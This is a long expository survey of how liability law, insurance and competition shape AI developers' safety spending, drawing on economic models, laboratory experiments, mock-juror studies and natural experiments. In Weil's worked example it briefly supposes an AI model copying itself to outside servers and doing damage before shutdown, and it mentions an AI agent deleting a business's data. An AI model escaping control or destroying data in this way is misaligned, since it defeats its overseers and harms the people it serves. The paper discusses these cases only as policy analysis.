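Each developer does better with standard testing whatever the other does, so both choose it, even though both would be better off if they could agree to test longer.

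Insurance with a premium based on testing does not solve this problem, because the premium equals the expected damages it replaces. Negligence does slightly better if courts demand extended testing, because developers then comply until the lost sales exceed $5 million. Requiring both developers to do extended testing would work better still, as would making each pay more than the harm it causes. In this example, damages about 28% higher than the harm would be enough.

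Trout thinks the effect of competition on AI safety depends on whether customers notice the problem. Customers notice when a chatbot makes up facts, so a developer that reduces such errors gains business. They rarely notice a lower chance of a catastrophe, so companies have less commercial reason to reduce that risk. As evidence, Trout cites news reports that leading developers rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities or finished them only after releasing a model, and a survey in which 70% of machine learning researchers said that safety research should have a higher priority. The news reports are more persuasive than the survey, since researchers in most fields would probably like their field's safety work to have more money.

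### Developers, deployers and the fees between them

Competition can also increase spending on safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a market in which one developer supplies an AI model to several competing deployers. Tsoy's example is travel agencies that use a chatbot to answer customers. The chatbot saves the agencies money but sometimes gives bad legal advice about cancelled bookings, which harms their reputations or leads to penalties.

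In the model, the developer first decides how much to spend on safety training, then negotiates a fee with each deployer. Each deployer decides how much safety training to add, and the deployers then compete for customers. More training reduces accidents, with diminishing returns. In the main version, only the deployers bear the cost of accidents.

Tsoy finds that deployers generally spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. Avoiding accidents lowers a deployer's costs and helps it take sales from competitors, whereas in the race above, safety meant delay and lost sales. But tougher competition can still reduce total safety spending in Tsoy's model by cutting the profits that pay for it.

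The developer, by contrast, may spend too little on safety. Although it isn't liable, it has some reason to make its model safer because deployers will pay more for a safer model. But its fee captures only part of what they gain. The companies together might be better off if the deployers paid the developer to do more safety training, but they negotiate separately and don't reach such a deal.

An extension of the model makes the developer liable as well. If this adds a new cost, it has two opposing effects. The direct effect is that accidents become more expensive, so preventing them is worth more. The indirect effect is that the whole business becomes less profitable, so the companies sell less and have less reason to invest. Apart from terms that do not change, spending on safety depends on this product before the developer is liable:

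(1 − a − w) × b

and on this one afterwards:

(1 − a − aₚ − w) × (b + bₚ)

Here 1 is the highest price that any customer would pay for a unit of a deployer's product, and w is the developer's cost of running the model. Of the deployer's own costs, b is the cost of accidents that more safety training could reduce, and a is everything else, including accidents that no training would prevent. The terms aₚ and bₚ divide the developer's new liability in the same way.

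Suppose the highest price is 100 cents, a + w is 60 cents, and b is 4 cents. Before the new liability, the product is (100 − 60) × 4 = 160. If the liability adds 2 cents for accidents that nobody can prevent and 2 cents for preventable ones, the product rises to 38 × 6 = 228, and the companies spend more on safety. If it instead adds 10 cents for unpreventable accidents and only 0.2 cents for preventable ones, the product falls to 30 × 4.2 = 126, and they spend less. In this model, liability therefore increases safety spending when it falls mainly on harm the companies know how to reduce.

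If the law only moves an existing cost from deployers to the developer, however, the developer raises its fees by the same amount. Safety spending and profits don't change, because the companies had already agreed on the arrangement that suited them best. On this view, much of the argument over whether developers or deployers should be liable is about what the contract between them will say.

That conclusion depends on assumptions that often fail. The companies have to be able to negotiate over both the fee and the deployer's safety work, and the model sets no limit on what a deployer can pay. If a travel agency is judgment-proof, making the developer liable creates a cost that neither company bore before, so both the direct and the indirect effects apply. A developer that lets anyone download its AI model for free has no fee to raise. Tsoy's model also assumes that the deployers are alike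 and that AI does not let any of them drive the others out of business. It covers only small, fairly frequent accidents, so it has little bearing on catastrophes.

### When insurers reduce harm

Besides setting premiums, insurers can inspect a customer, require certain precautions, refuse coverage, pay for safety research, or lobby for stricter regulation. In a December 2025 article, Trout examines when these measures outweigh moral hazard, so that insured firms cause less harm than uninsured ones. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurer, though it did not fund the research.

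The framework has two steps. The first step is to identify what makes firms careless without insurance, because if they already take the right amount of care, insurance can only reduce it. Besides limited assets and competition, Trout's list includes managers who expect to change jobs before a rare disaster happens, overconfident founders, and firms that count on a government rescue. The second step is to determine whether insurers can and will correct the problem, which depends on the kind of customer, risk and insurer, and on how the insurance market works.

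One of Trout's successful cases is American car insurers, which jointly fund a research institute that develops safety technology and rates how well cars protect people in a crash. Safer cars reduce claims for all of them, so they have a reason to share the cost. But Trout describes such cooperation as exceptional. Critics have documented insurers that charged too little to win customers, and others that encouraged customers to comply only on paper or hide information to avoid liability.

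Trout expects insurance to help most with AI catastrophes that harm people other than the developer's customers. Market pressure is weakest there, and existing insurance covers little of the loss. Insurance brokers generally expect current policies to pay for most of the small AI accidents seen so far, such as a chatbot's mistakes. But the policies almost always have exclusions, such as for failures of critical infrastructure, and they limit the payment for any single claim.

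Trout does not think that limited assets are the main problem for the largest developers. A company can buy at most about $20 billion of commercial insurance, and Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could each pay that much themselves. In 2025, Trout thought a bill that size could bankrupt many start-ups, though possibly not Anthropic, which might be able to raise more money. Trout also warned that the start-ups' finances were too volatile to be sure.

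The conclusion about limited assets surprised Trout, whose earlier work had treated them as the industry's main problem. Trout now gives more weight to the race between developers and to their ability to copy safety research that a rival paid for. An insurer that covered several developers would gain from research that made all of them safer. It would also have no stake in which of them won the race, so it could refuse to cover any developer that skipped extended testing.

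That works only if the developer can't find a more lenient insurer. Trout therefore proposes a mandate that covers only catastrophes and encourages the creation of one specialised insurer, preferably a mutual owned by its customers. The mandate would bar a developer from using an insurer it alone owns. Trout also thinks strict liability would suit the scheme better than negligence, because insurers would gain less from helping customers contest claims.

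In the worked example, the insurer would have to distinguish a 2% chance of an accident from a 0.2% chance, in an industry with almost no record of such accidents. A single insurer that misjudged the risk would misjudge it for every developer at once. Trout argues that the largest developers can pay $20 billion. This goes against the usual case for compulsory insurance, so it is more credible coming from an insurer's employee. The case for a mandate depends instead on the insurer being a capable private regulator, and Trout's own examples show that insurers have often failed at this.

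### Punitive damages for near misses

Some harms would cost more than any developer or insurer could pay. In an essay for Noema, Weil imagines an AI system that kills a million people. The damages would bankrupt the system's developer and exceed any plausible insurance policy, so the developer would have no financial reason to care whether the death toll was one million or two million.

Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI comes from catastrophes of this kind. Weil proposes making developers pay for the risk earlier. When an AI system causes a smaller accident that could have been a catastrophe, the court would add punitive damages for the larger risk the developer had taken.

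Suppose a model has a one-in-100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe that does $10 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $100 million. The model also has a 1% chance of a related but smaller accident, in which it copies itself to outside servers and does $50 million of damage before engineers shut it down. If that happens, the court orders the developer to pay the $50 million plus $10 billion in punitive damages. Before release, the developer therefore expects to pay $100 million in punitive damages (1% of $10 billion), which equals the expected harm from the catastrophe.

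Many developers could not pay $10 billion either, so the proposal also needs insurance. A Harvard College (2026) notice for a talk by Weil describes a framework that combines strict liability, punitive damages and insurance requirements that rise with a model's dangerous capabilities.

One objection is that developers would prevent the near misses and leave the catastrophic risk alone. For example, a hypothetical $20 million patch that stops the smaller accident but has no effect on the catastrophe would save the developer about $100 million in expected liability while reducing expected harm by only $500,000. Society would also lose the smaller accident as a warning. In a reply to comments on *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil agrees that this could happen. The suggested solution is to base punitive damages on how closely the two risks are linked, so that they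 are high only if the cheapest ways to prevent the smaller accident would also have made the catastrophe less likely.

With this adjustment, the court in the example would award little or nothing beyond the $50 million, so the developer would have no reason to buy the useless patch. But the developer would also have no financial reason to reduce the risk of the catastrophe, unless other near misses were more closely linked to that risk.

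The size of the award would also be hard to set, because a court would have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened. If it put the chance at one in 10 million instead of one in 100,000, the punitive damages would fall from $10 billion to $100 million. AI experts disagree by at least that much. Weil says that most objections to the proposals come from people who doubt that AI poses a catastrophic risk or that such a law could pass. The first group would presumably want awards close to zero. The second group also has a point, because American courts now tightly limit punitive damages.

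Even if courts could make good estimates, the proposal could deter only those large disasters that are linked to smaller, likelier accidents, as Weil accepts. If a developer's managers expect a catastrophe to come without any near misses, they will not expect to pay for the risk. Weil is unsure whether any politically realistic policy would do much to reduce such dangers.

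## Experiments with volunteers, mock jurors and AI models

The theory described so far assumes that a firm works out what each option would cost it and picks the cheapest. Economists have tested this assumption in laboratories, with volunteers in place of firms and small sums of real money in place of damages. Researchers can change only the liability rule and measure how much care each person takes.

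### Paying to prevent an accident

*Relative Performance of Liability Rules* (Angelova, Armantier and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment with 180 students in Jena, Germany. Each student first earned 40 tokens, worth about €6.70, by adding up numbers. They then played two games of five rounds. In each round, a student had a 5% chance of causing an accident that would cost another student all their tokens, 30 in some sessions and 50 in others. The student could pay one token to cut that chance to 1%.

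When the victim had 30 tokens, paying the token prevented an average of 1.2 tokens of harm, so it was worth doing. Under strict liability, paying would save the student those 1.2 tokens. Under negligence, it would save the student an average of 1.5 tokens, because a student who had paid owed nothing after an accident. Without liability, it would save the student nothing.

| Rule | Predicted share of decisions to take care | Actual share |
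|---|---|---|
| No liability | 0% | 50% |
| Strict liability | 100% | 66% |
| Negligence | 100% | 70% |

Liability made students more careful, but much less so than predicted, mainly because students often paid to protect a stranger even when they had no financial reason to. Liability seems to have mostly affected students who described themselves as selfish. The small difference between the two rules could easily be due to chance.

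The 66% is weaker evidence against the theory than it seems. With a 30-token loss, taking care left a strictly liable student better off by only 0.2 tokens a round on average, or about three euro cents. Some students probably didn't notice the difference or didn't think it mattered.

An earlier experiment, Kornhauser and Schotter's *An Experimental Study of Single-Actor Accidents* (1990), did find a difference between the rules. According to Angelova and colleagues, participants under negligence took the required level of care for 35 rounds, as long as it was at or not far above the efficient level. Under strict liability, they took too much care at first and too little towards the end. One plausible reason is that a negligence standard gives people a target, whereas strict liability leaves them to work out the right amount of care themselves. The experiments also differed in that Kornhauser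 and Schotter let people choose any amount of care, gave them their money instead of making them earn it, and had no real victims.

The Jena sessions with a 50-token loss were meant to show what happens when people can't pay for all the harm they cause. Care barely changed, at 64% under strict liability compared with 68% when the loss was 30 tokens. This doesn't contradict the theory of judgment-proof firms, because care was worth its cost to any strictly liable student with more than 25 tokens, and the students always had at least 35. A proper test would have left some students below that threshold, with 20 tokens for example.

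Garcia, Jacob and Lambert ran another experiment, reported in *Efficiency of Liability-Sharing Rules*, in which two firms jointly caused a harm that each could pay to reduce. A lack of assets did lead firms to spend too little on safety. Which way of dividing liability worked better depended on how much money each firm had.

### Harm that is sometimes worth causing

A firm can also be too cautious, but the Jena game could not show this because care was always the right choice. *Laws and Norms* (Deffains, Espinosa and Fluet, 2019) describes a game in which players could take too much care or too little. The experiment put 196 people in Québec and Strasbourg into groups of four. In each of 20 rounds, everyone chose between a harmless act that paid 6 tokens and a harmful one that cost the rest of the group 12 tokens in total. The harmful act paid 14, 16, 20 or 22 tokens, depending on a private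 random draw. The group as a whole was better off with the harmful act only when it paid 20 or 22.

People who chose the harmful act always owed the 12 tokens under strict liability, but under negligence they owed them only if the act paid 14 or 16 tokens. The researchers enforced the rule every time in some sessions and only half the time in others, much as a court might fail to trace half the harms an AI system causes.

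| Share choosing the harmful act when it paid | 14 | 16 | 20 | 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability, always enforced | 10% | 18% | 83% | 91% |
| Negligence, always enforced | 15% | 15% | 94% | 97% |
| Strict liability, enforced half the time | 42% | 64% | 84% | 97% |
| Negligence, enforced half the time | 54% | 75% | 99% | 99% |

With no liability, 88% chose the harmful act when it paid 14 tokens and 97% when it paid 16. Full enforcement cut both figures to less than 20%. Half enforcement also lowered them, although it should have had no effect on purely selfish people, who would still have gained by causing harm.

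Deffains and colleagues conclude that a liability rule makes people care more about others, as well as changing what they pay. They estimate that when there was no law, people weighted others' losses 28% as heavily as their own gains. The figure was 37% under negligence and 50% under strict liability. In a more detailed version of the analysis, the difference between negligence and strict liability was no longer statistically significant.

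Strict liability also deterred some acts whose benefits exceeded their harm. When the act paid 20 tokens and enforcement was certain, 17% of people under strict liability held back, compared with 6% under negligence. Those under strict liability ended up with 6 tokens by holding back, when acting would have left them with 8 after damages. The reason for excessive caution given in the theory section, that a developer doesn't collect all the benefits of its model, doesn't apply here because the act benefited only the player. These players seem to have disliked causing harm even when they would pay for it.

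Players could also express disapproval of each other after every round. They disapproved of players they thought had caused harm, regardless of whether the harm was worthwhile or the victims had received compensation. If the public reacts to AI accidents in the same way, a careful company would get much of the same bad publicity as a careless one.

A negligence ruling may influence people through more than money. *Unpacking Negligence Liability* (Eisenberg and Engel, 2016) separated the standard of behaviour, the blame for falling short of it and the payment to the victim. According to Deffains and colleagues' summary of the results, each had its own effect.

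Cardi, Penfield and Yoon (2012) found weaker evidence that lawsuits deter risk-taking in *Does Tort Law Deter Individuals?* They asked more than 700 first-year law students how likely they would be to do various risky things, and randomly varied what they told them about the law. The threat of criminal punishment made students much less willing to take the risks, but the threat of a lawsuit had no statistically significant effect. These students were answering hypothetical questions with no money at stake, whereas players in the laboratory knew exactly what an accident would cost. A large company is probably closer to the laboratory players in this respect, because it can pay lawyers to estimate that cost.

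### An AI race between two players

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) made people race a rival, which none of the experiments above did. They recruited volunteers online, 340 of whom finished. Each played a company in a technological race against one other person. In every round, a player moved forward 1 step by developing safely or 1.5 steps by developing unsafely. An unsafe move also immediately earned 1.4 tokens more than a safe one. The race lasted at least five rounds and nine on average, and players didn't know when it would end. The leader at the end won 100 tokens, worth £2, or the players split the prize if they tied.

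Unsafe moves also increased the risk of a setback that would wipe out everything the player had earned in the race. Only players who won or tied could suffer this setback. The researchers set the risk at 10%, 60% or 90% for a player who always moved unsafely, and it was half as high for a player who did so half the time.

The average payoffs, in tokens, follow from these rules:

| Maximum risk | Both always safe | Both always unsafe | Unsafe against a safe rival | Safe against an unsafe rival |
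|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 5 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 5 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 5 |

At a maximum risk of 60% or 90%, two players who always moved safely would do far better than two who never did. Yet after the first round, 56% of moves were unsafe at both levels, so the comparison the researchers had planned in advance showed no effect. In the 10% version, which they added later, 64% of moves were unsafe, a modest difference that was only just statistically significant.

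Part of the explanation is that a single unsafe move is enough to beat a rival who always moves safely. In a nine-round race, one unsafe move brings only a 10% chance of a setback, even when the maximum risk is 90%. A high maximum risk is therefore a much stronger reason to avoid moving unsafely in every round than to avoid doing so once. But this can't fully explain why players moved unsafely more than half the time.

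The rival's behaviour mattered more. The odds of an unsafe move were about twice as high if the rival had just made one, while a player's taste for gambling, measured beforehand, did not predict unsafe moves. The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Players who were behind were more likely to move unsafely if both players had just moved safely, but this was statistically significant in only one version of the analysis. After making an unsafe move themselves, players who were behind tended to be less likely to make another. The researchers also looked for these patterns only after their planned tests had failed.

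The setback resembles liability in that taking more risks raises the expected loss. It also takes all of the player's winnings and no more, just as a huge judgment against a company with few assets would take only those assets. But nobody else is harmed in this game, so the size of the loss doesn't depend on harm. A player who loses the race never pays, whereas a developer that comes second in a real race is still liable for the accidents its model causes. And because a player who always moves safely faces no risk, the game can't be used to compare strict liability with negligence. Fernández Domingos and Han suggest adding liability in future versions.

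Even so, the result is a reason for caution about the race described in the previous section, where damages about 28% higher than the harm were enough to make both developers test properly. The players in this experiment did not change their behaviour when their maximum risk rose by half, from 60% to 90%. If companies respond as much to each other as these players did, making accidents more expensive may do less than a rule that binds both rivals at once.

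### The same race played by language models

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) tested AI models on the same game in August 2026. Over the first five rounds, the human players had moved unsafely 56% of the time. The rate was 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, 22% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, and between 73% and 83% for three of Google's Gemini models. GPT-5.4-nano came closest to the human average, at 54%.

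The best predictor of behaviour was the maximum risk for two of the Gemini models, and the rival's last move for Claude Sonnet 5 and for humans. Most of the models kept to a narrow range of behaviour, while human players ranged from very cautious to very aggressive.

It is unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues checked this thoroughly for only one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that was not among the seven above. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but could work out the current state of the race only 37% of the time and the expected payoff 17%. Its behaviour also depended on the story around the game. Under identical rules, it never moved unsafely with one story but did so about a third of the time with another.

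On this evidence, if researchers compare liability rules by testing language models instead of volunteers, the result could depend more on the choice of model and the wording of the instructions than on the rule. Researchers may be tempted to use language models because they are cheap to test.

### How mock jurors divide fault

A company's incentives also depend on how juries divide the blame in real lawsuits. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases where an AI system had contributed to harm. Each person judged two of four cases. In one, which was much like the florist's, an AI system had deleted a business's data, but here the victim had ignored two emails recommending backups.

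The jurors first divided fault among the victim, the user, the deployer and the AI system. About 36% blamed the AI system in at least one case. The researchers then explained that an AI system is not a legal person and can't be at fault, and asked the jurors to divide fault again.

In 73% of the answers that had blamed the AI system, jurors moved at least part of its share to the victim or the user. If they had treated the system like an employee, whose fault usually goes to the employer, the whole share would have gone to the company that deployed it. Some of these jurors had only scaled up everyone's share in proportion. Even allowing for that, the victim or the user received extra blame in 27% of the answers.

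Three jurors in a case about a leaked manuscript began with the same split: 10% to the victim, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI system. They then revised it in three different ways. Applied to the florist's $60,000 loss, with the software firm as deployer and the accountant as user, their answers would have these results if each party paid only for its own share:

| Where the AI system's share goes | Florist bears | Software firm pays | Accountant pays |
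|---|---|---|---|
| All to the deployer | $6,000 | $33,000 | $21,000 |
| To everyone in proportion | $7,200 | $28,200 | $24,600 |
| Mostly to the victim and the user | $15,000 | $18,000 | $27,000 |

Suppose the software firm could prevent ten accidents like this one by spending $250,000 on a safeguard. If the firm expects the first split, the safeguard saves it $330,000 in damages and is worth building. If it expects the third split, the safeguard saves it only $180,000, so it leaves the safeguard out, although the accidents would do $600,000 of harm. The third split also gives the florist and the accountant more reason to be careful. That is useful if they can prevent the accident cheaply, for example by keeping backups, but neither can redesign the agent.

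Many American states already divide damages by share of fault, and a Colorado law will do the same for developers and deployers in some discrimination cases from January 2027. The main alternative is joint and several liability, which lets the victim collect the full award from any defendant who is partly at fault. Under that rule, the florist in the third split could collect $45,000 from the software firm if the accountant had no money, and the safeguard would again be worth building. Nguyen and colleagues recommend this rule for careless deployers and users of generative AI, but acknowledge that it doesn't help when jurors shift blame to the victim.

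Some states also have thresholds. A victim may get nothing if they bear any fault, for example, or if they bear half or more. In the last part of the experiment, the researchers told some jurors about a threshold and showed them how much money each split would produce. Jurors who felt sorry for a victim could have adjusted their percentages to get round the rule, but few did. Only 4% of answers crossed the threshold, compared with 2% among jurors who hadn't been told about it. One juror cut a victim's fault from 50% to 49%, just enough for the victim to be paid, and gave almost the same explanation as before.

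This was a weak test of some thresholds, because many jurors had started too far from them for a small adjustment to matter. Real juries may also behave differently, since they hear from lawyers and have to agree on a verdict. Nguyen and colleagues cite Best and Donohue (2012), who found that real juries were less likely to put most of the blame on victims in states where doing so would leave the victims with nothing. But if jurors mostly do not adjust blame to get around thresholds, a company can escape payment entirely by showing that the victim was half to blame. Sending customers warnings may then be cheaper for it than building a safer agent.

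### From small games to large companies

The students in Jena earned an average of €8.65 for an hour's work, and the most anyone could win in the AI race experiment was a £5 bonus. A developer that makes decisions worth millions has more reason to calculate its costs and can hire people to do it, so it may follow the theory more closely than students do. It would be less likely to overlook a precaution that pays for itself, but also less likely to pay for one out of kindness, as the Jena students did in half their decisions when there was no liability.

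In other ways, a company has a harder task. The students knew that a token would cut the chance of an accident from 5% to 1%, while an AI developer can only guess what another month of testing would achieve. The students also paid for their accidents out of their own earnings within the hour, but an AI company might pay years later, after the manager who approved the release has left. Games like these are therefore better evidence of whether a rule increases or reduces care than of how much it would affect a company.

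They also leave out the activity level, where strict liability has its main theoretical advantage over negligence. Angelova and colleagues left that test to later researchers. In their game, as in the AI race, players chose how carefully to act but couldn't choose to do less of the activity.

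## Statistical studies of liability raised or removed: small aircraft, medical devices and hospitals

Real manufacturers and doctors, unlike players in a laboratory game, can respond to liability by launching fewer products or turning away risky patients. Researchers can measure such responses with a natural experiment. Suppose a state caps malpractice damages, and injuries in its hospitals then rise from 100 to 112 per 10,000 patients. If injuries rise from 100 to 107 in states that did not change their law, a researcher would attribute only 5 of the extra 12 injuries to the cap. This is reasonable if injuries would have followed the same trend in all these states without the cap, so researchers usually check whether the trends matched in earlier years.

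### Small aircraft

Small planes last for decades, and before 1994 people hurt in a crash could sue an American manufacturer over any plane it had ever made. For Cessna, that meant planes going back to 1927. Deliveries of aircraft other than airliners and military planes fell from nearly 18,000 in 1979 to 1,300 in 1993, according to *Remembering GARA* (2024), an article in the aviation trade publication AIN. Cessna stopped making piston-engine planes, and Piper went bankrupt. Many people blamed the lawsuits, and pilots' associations lobbied for a limit even though their members would lose the right to sue.

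The result was the General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994, which ends a manufacturer's liability for a small plane 18 years after its first delivery. A new 18-year period starts for each replacement part. People who were not aboard, such as someone hit on the ground, can still sue. So can anyone who proves that the manufacturer knowingly hid relevant information from the aviation regulator.

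Helland and Tabarrok (2012), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, used the 18-year limit to study owners and pilots. They compared planes more than 18 years old with younger planes, before and after the law changed. Accidents became about 13.6% less likely once the manufacturer's liability ended, according to Tabarrok's *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (Marginal Revolution, 2013).

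In a 2008 draft, Helland and Tabarrok estimated that accidents fell by about 11%, from roughly 7 a year per 1,000 planes. They also ran several checks. Among planes that turned 18 after the law passed, accidents fell by nearly 12%. When they pretended that the law had passed in 1987, they found no fall, as expected. Comparing 17-year-old planes with 19-year-old ones suggested a fall of about 15%, but this could have been chance.

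Owners and pilots seem to have changed their behavior. They retired some old planes, and night flying, which is more dangerous, fell by about two-thirds from an already low level. The evidence that they flew fewer hours overall is weak.

Helland and Tabarrok also tested whether pilots took more precautions. They had to rely on accident reports, which tend to leave out the most careful pilots because they crash less. They therefore looked separately at accidents that investigators had blamed entirely on the weather, since bad weather is more likely to make careful and careless pilots alike crash. In those accidents, the share of recorded precautions that pilots and owners had taken, such as wearing a seat belt or having the plane inspected, rose by about 5 percentage points, compared with an average of 57%.

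It is less clear that the law prevented serious crashes. In the 2008 draft, the fall in accidents came almost entirely from minor ones. Tabarrok's summary of the final version also reports a notable fall in major accidents that didn't involve mechanical failure.

The study measures moral hazard among owners and pilots. Manufacturers had designed these planes at least 18 years before their liability ended, so the change could not have affected the designs. The study therefore doesn't show how liability affects the design of new planes, for which manufacturers remained liable for 18 years. Cessna and Piper returned to making small planes soon after the law passed. This suggests that less liability led to more production, but there is no comparison group, and the American economy was growing at the time.

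The result also weakens one of Shavell's arguments for strict liability, that people who might be killed or badly hurt will protect themselves whatever compensation the law offers. Pilots risk their lives, yet they became more careful when they could no longer sue. Users of AI agents, who mostly risk money and data, might respond even more to losing the right to sue.

But an aircraft manufacturer has little control over a plane it sold decades ago, while an AI developer that runs a model on its own servers can change it at any time. If a law ended the developer's liability some time after release, users might supervise their agents more closely, but the developer would have less reason to fix the agents, and the aircraft study provides evidence only about how users respond.

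Rubin and Shepherd (2007) also found fewer accidents where liability was lower. They estimated that the various limits American states placed on liability between 1981 and 2000 led to 24,000 fewer accidental deaths, not counting road accidents. They suggest that people took more precautions, or that lower liability costs made medicines and safety equipment cheaper. These explanations are more speculative than Helland and Tabarrok's, because data on deaths can't show how people behaved.

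### Implants and their suppliers

Liability can also affect companies that nobody has sued, if their suppliers fear lawsuits. This happened to American makers of medical implants in the 1990s.

Vitek, the leading maker of artificial jaw joints, went bankrupt in 1990 after widespread problems with its implants. Patients sued DuPont, which had supplied the plastic and had the money to pay. Around the same time, a leading maker of silicone breast implants went bankrupt, and patients sued the silicone suppliers. These large chemical companies had sold their materials on the understanding that device makers would do the safety testing. Implants brought in only a small part of their revenue, so a growing number stopped supplying implant makers.

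*When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) compared American patents for implants with patents for other medical devices between 1985 and 1995. It excluded jaw and breast implants because the scandals over them could have directly discouraged work on them. Patents for the remaining implants still fell 36% after 1990 relative to patents for non-implant devices.

American implant makers' patents fell even relative to those of foreign implant makers, which had better access to foreign suppliers. A general loss of interest in implants among patients and doctors does not easily explain this difference, because it should have hurt foreign firms too. The chemical companies' own patenting did not noticeably decline, even at DuPont.

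In 1998, Congress exempted material suppliers from liability if they took no part in designing or making an implant. Implant patents recovered gradually, four to five years later, although Galasso and Luo don't claim to have measured how much of the recovery the law caused. They estimate that the missing implants cost society at least $4.1 billion a year. That figure doesn't subtract the injuries those implants might have caused.

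Galasso and Luo think something similar could happen in AI and robotics. They argue that the risk is greatest when harm is hard to predict and many of the firms that build on a supplier's product are small enough to go bankrupt if sued. Suppose an AI developer earns $2 million a year from medical start-ups and expects lawsuits over their products to cost it $5 million. In Tsoy's model, it would raise its fees to cover the cost, but the start-ups might not be able to pay another $3 million between them. The developer might then ban medical uses of its AI, losing little itself even if the start-ups' products were worth far more than $5 million to patients.

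The start-ups might switch to a model that anyone can download, from a foreign developer that is hard to sue. Patients would then be no safer, though the original developer would look more cautious.

DuPont sold a standard plastic and could do little to make a jaw implant safer except refuse to supply it, whereas an AI developer can train its model to give better medical advice. Liability might therefore lead the developer to improve the model, at least if it knows how to prevent the errors that cause lawsuits.

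### Device makers facing lawsuits

Lawsuits against device makers themselves have had narrower effects. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) followed 45 leading firms from 1995 to 2020. Sixteen of them faced a total of more than 215,000 claims in mass litigation, in which courts group similar claims together. Galasso and Luo counted new products by firms' applications to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American regulator, for permission to sell them.

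In the product categories that attracted these lawsuits, a firm had a 37% chance of applying in a given year when it wasn't facing litigation. During litigation, this fell by about 40%, to roughly 22%. Other firms in the same category cut back about half as much, although nobody had sued them. Neither group launched fewer products in other categories, even closely related ones. Litigation typically lasted about seven years, and applications returned to normal around the second year after it ended.

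Research did not slow down in the same way. The firms' patenting held up during litigation, and a larger share of their patents concerned safety. Some firms may have held back products because plaintiffs can use a redesign as evidence that the original was defective. Consistent with this, Galasso and Luo found that firms waited until litigation ended to release products, whether the case was short or long. If they had only needed time to develop safer devices, firms in long cases should have started releasing more products before the end.

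Devices that firms introduced during litigation seem to have been safer than earlier ones, and those introduced afterwards safer still. The newer devices had fewer reports of deaths and injuries, and such reports made up a smaller share of all their reported problems. But the researchers had no data on how many patients used each device, so reports may have fallen because doctors used the new devices less often or avoided them for their sickest patients.

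Liability may therefore slow releases and make products safer at the same time, so a study that measured only launch dates or only injuries would miss one of these effects. But a lawsuit could also lead an AI developer to put off an update that would protect everyone else. If the developer of the florist's agent added a confirmation step while the florist was suing, the florist's lawyer might present it as proof that the original agent was defective. A seven-year delay would hurt an AI developer far more than a maker of hip joints, however, because its rivals would release several generations of models in that time.

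A reasonable objection to the study is that bad publicity about a device might both attract lawyers and make the firm reluctant to launch another. When Galasso and Luo compared only very similar devices within the same firm, the estimated fall was half as large and only weakly significant. But they also used two regulatory changes that affected the number of lawsuits for other reasons, and each gave an estimated fall of more than 40%.

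The first change concerned reports of injuries and malfunctions, which the FDA usually publishes and lawyers search for possible cases. Between 1999 and 2019, however, the FDA let some manufacturers submit reports to a non-public database, which eventually held 5.8 million of them. Only the public reports made lawsuits more likely.

That result matters for laws that require AI developers to report incidents. If the government publishes the reports, victims will find it easier to sue, which strengthens the effect of liability. But developers will also have more reason to report as little as they can. Ramakrishnan has a similar fear, that they will avoid looking for dangers in their models.

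### Device makers shielded from lawsuits

The second change limited the liability of some device makers. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that patients could not use state law to challenge aspects of a device, typically its design, that the FDA had already examined in its strictest review. The ruling did not protect makers of devices that went through a quicker process, which requires only that a device be substantially equivalent to one already on sale.

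Galasso and Luo found that lawsuits over the shielded devices fell after the decision, compared with lawsuits over other high-risk devices. Some lawsuits continued, but the firms facing them no longer launched fewer products. This may be because the remaining lawsuits were more often about manufacturing defects, which a firm can correct without changing its plans for new designs.

The shield therefore seems to have removed an obstacle to new products. Galasso and Luo did not test whether it also made them more dangerous. Even if shielded devices stayed just as safe, the result might not apply to AI, because the FDA had reviewed evidence on each device before the shield took effect, and no American regulator examines general-purpose AI models this way before release.

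These results all concern actual lawsuits. The prospect of being sued can have a different effect, because a firm can still avoid the lawsuit by making a safer product. Galasso and Luo cite two studies of this. Viscusi and Moore (1993) found that large American firms with higher liability insurance costs spent more on research. Galasso and Luo (2017) found that medical device patenting declined in states that reduced doctors' liability, compared with other states. One possible reason is that doctors with less to fear from lawsuits are less interested in buying safer equipment. The 2017 study is stronger evidence because it used changes in the law. Viscusi and Moore's result might only mean that firms that do a lot of research also tend to make risky products.

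### Caps on malpractice damages

Patients who sue a doctor generally have to prove negligence. Many American states have capped the damages these patients can recover, usually by limiting compensation for pain and suffering but not for costs such as medical bills. If liability makes doctors more careful, caps should lead to more injuries.

Most of the evidence does not show this. Mello, Frakes and colleagues (2020), in *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality*, reviewed 37 studies, some of which measured several outcomes:

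| Outcome | Number of studies | No sign that liability improved care | Some sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care in childbirth | 16 | 9 | 7 |
| Deaths, outside childbirth | 20 | 15 | 5 |
| Readmissions and avoidable admissions | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Other measures, such as patient satisfaction | 12 | 7 | 5 |

Even some of the studies in the last column offer little support. In one childbirth study that Mello and colleagues describe, only 2 of 56 tests were statistically significant, no more than chance would produce.

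Other studies found stronger evidence that caps harm patients. According to the review, Currie and MacLeod (2008) linked caps to more preventable complications in childbirth, but not to lower Apgar scores, which doctors use to rate a newborn's condition. *The deterrent effect of tort law* (Zabinski and Black, 2022) linked caps to more preventable injuries and other adverse events in hospitals. An earlier version, whose abstract Public Citizen published, studied five states that adopted caps between 2003 and 2005.

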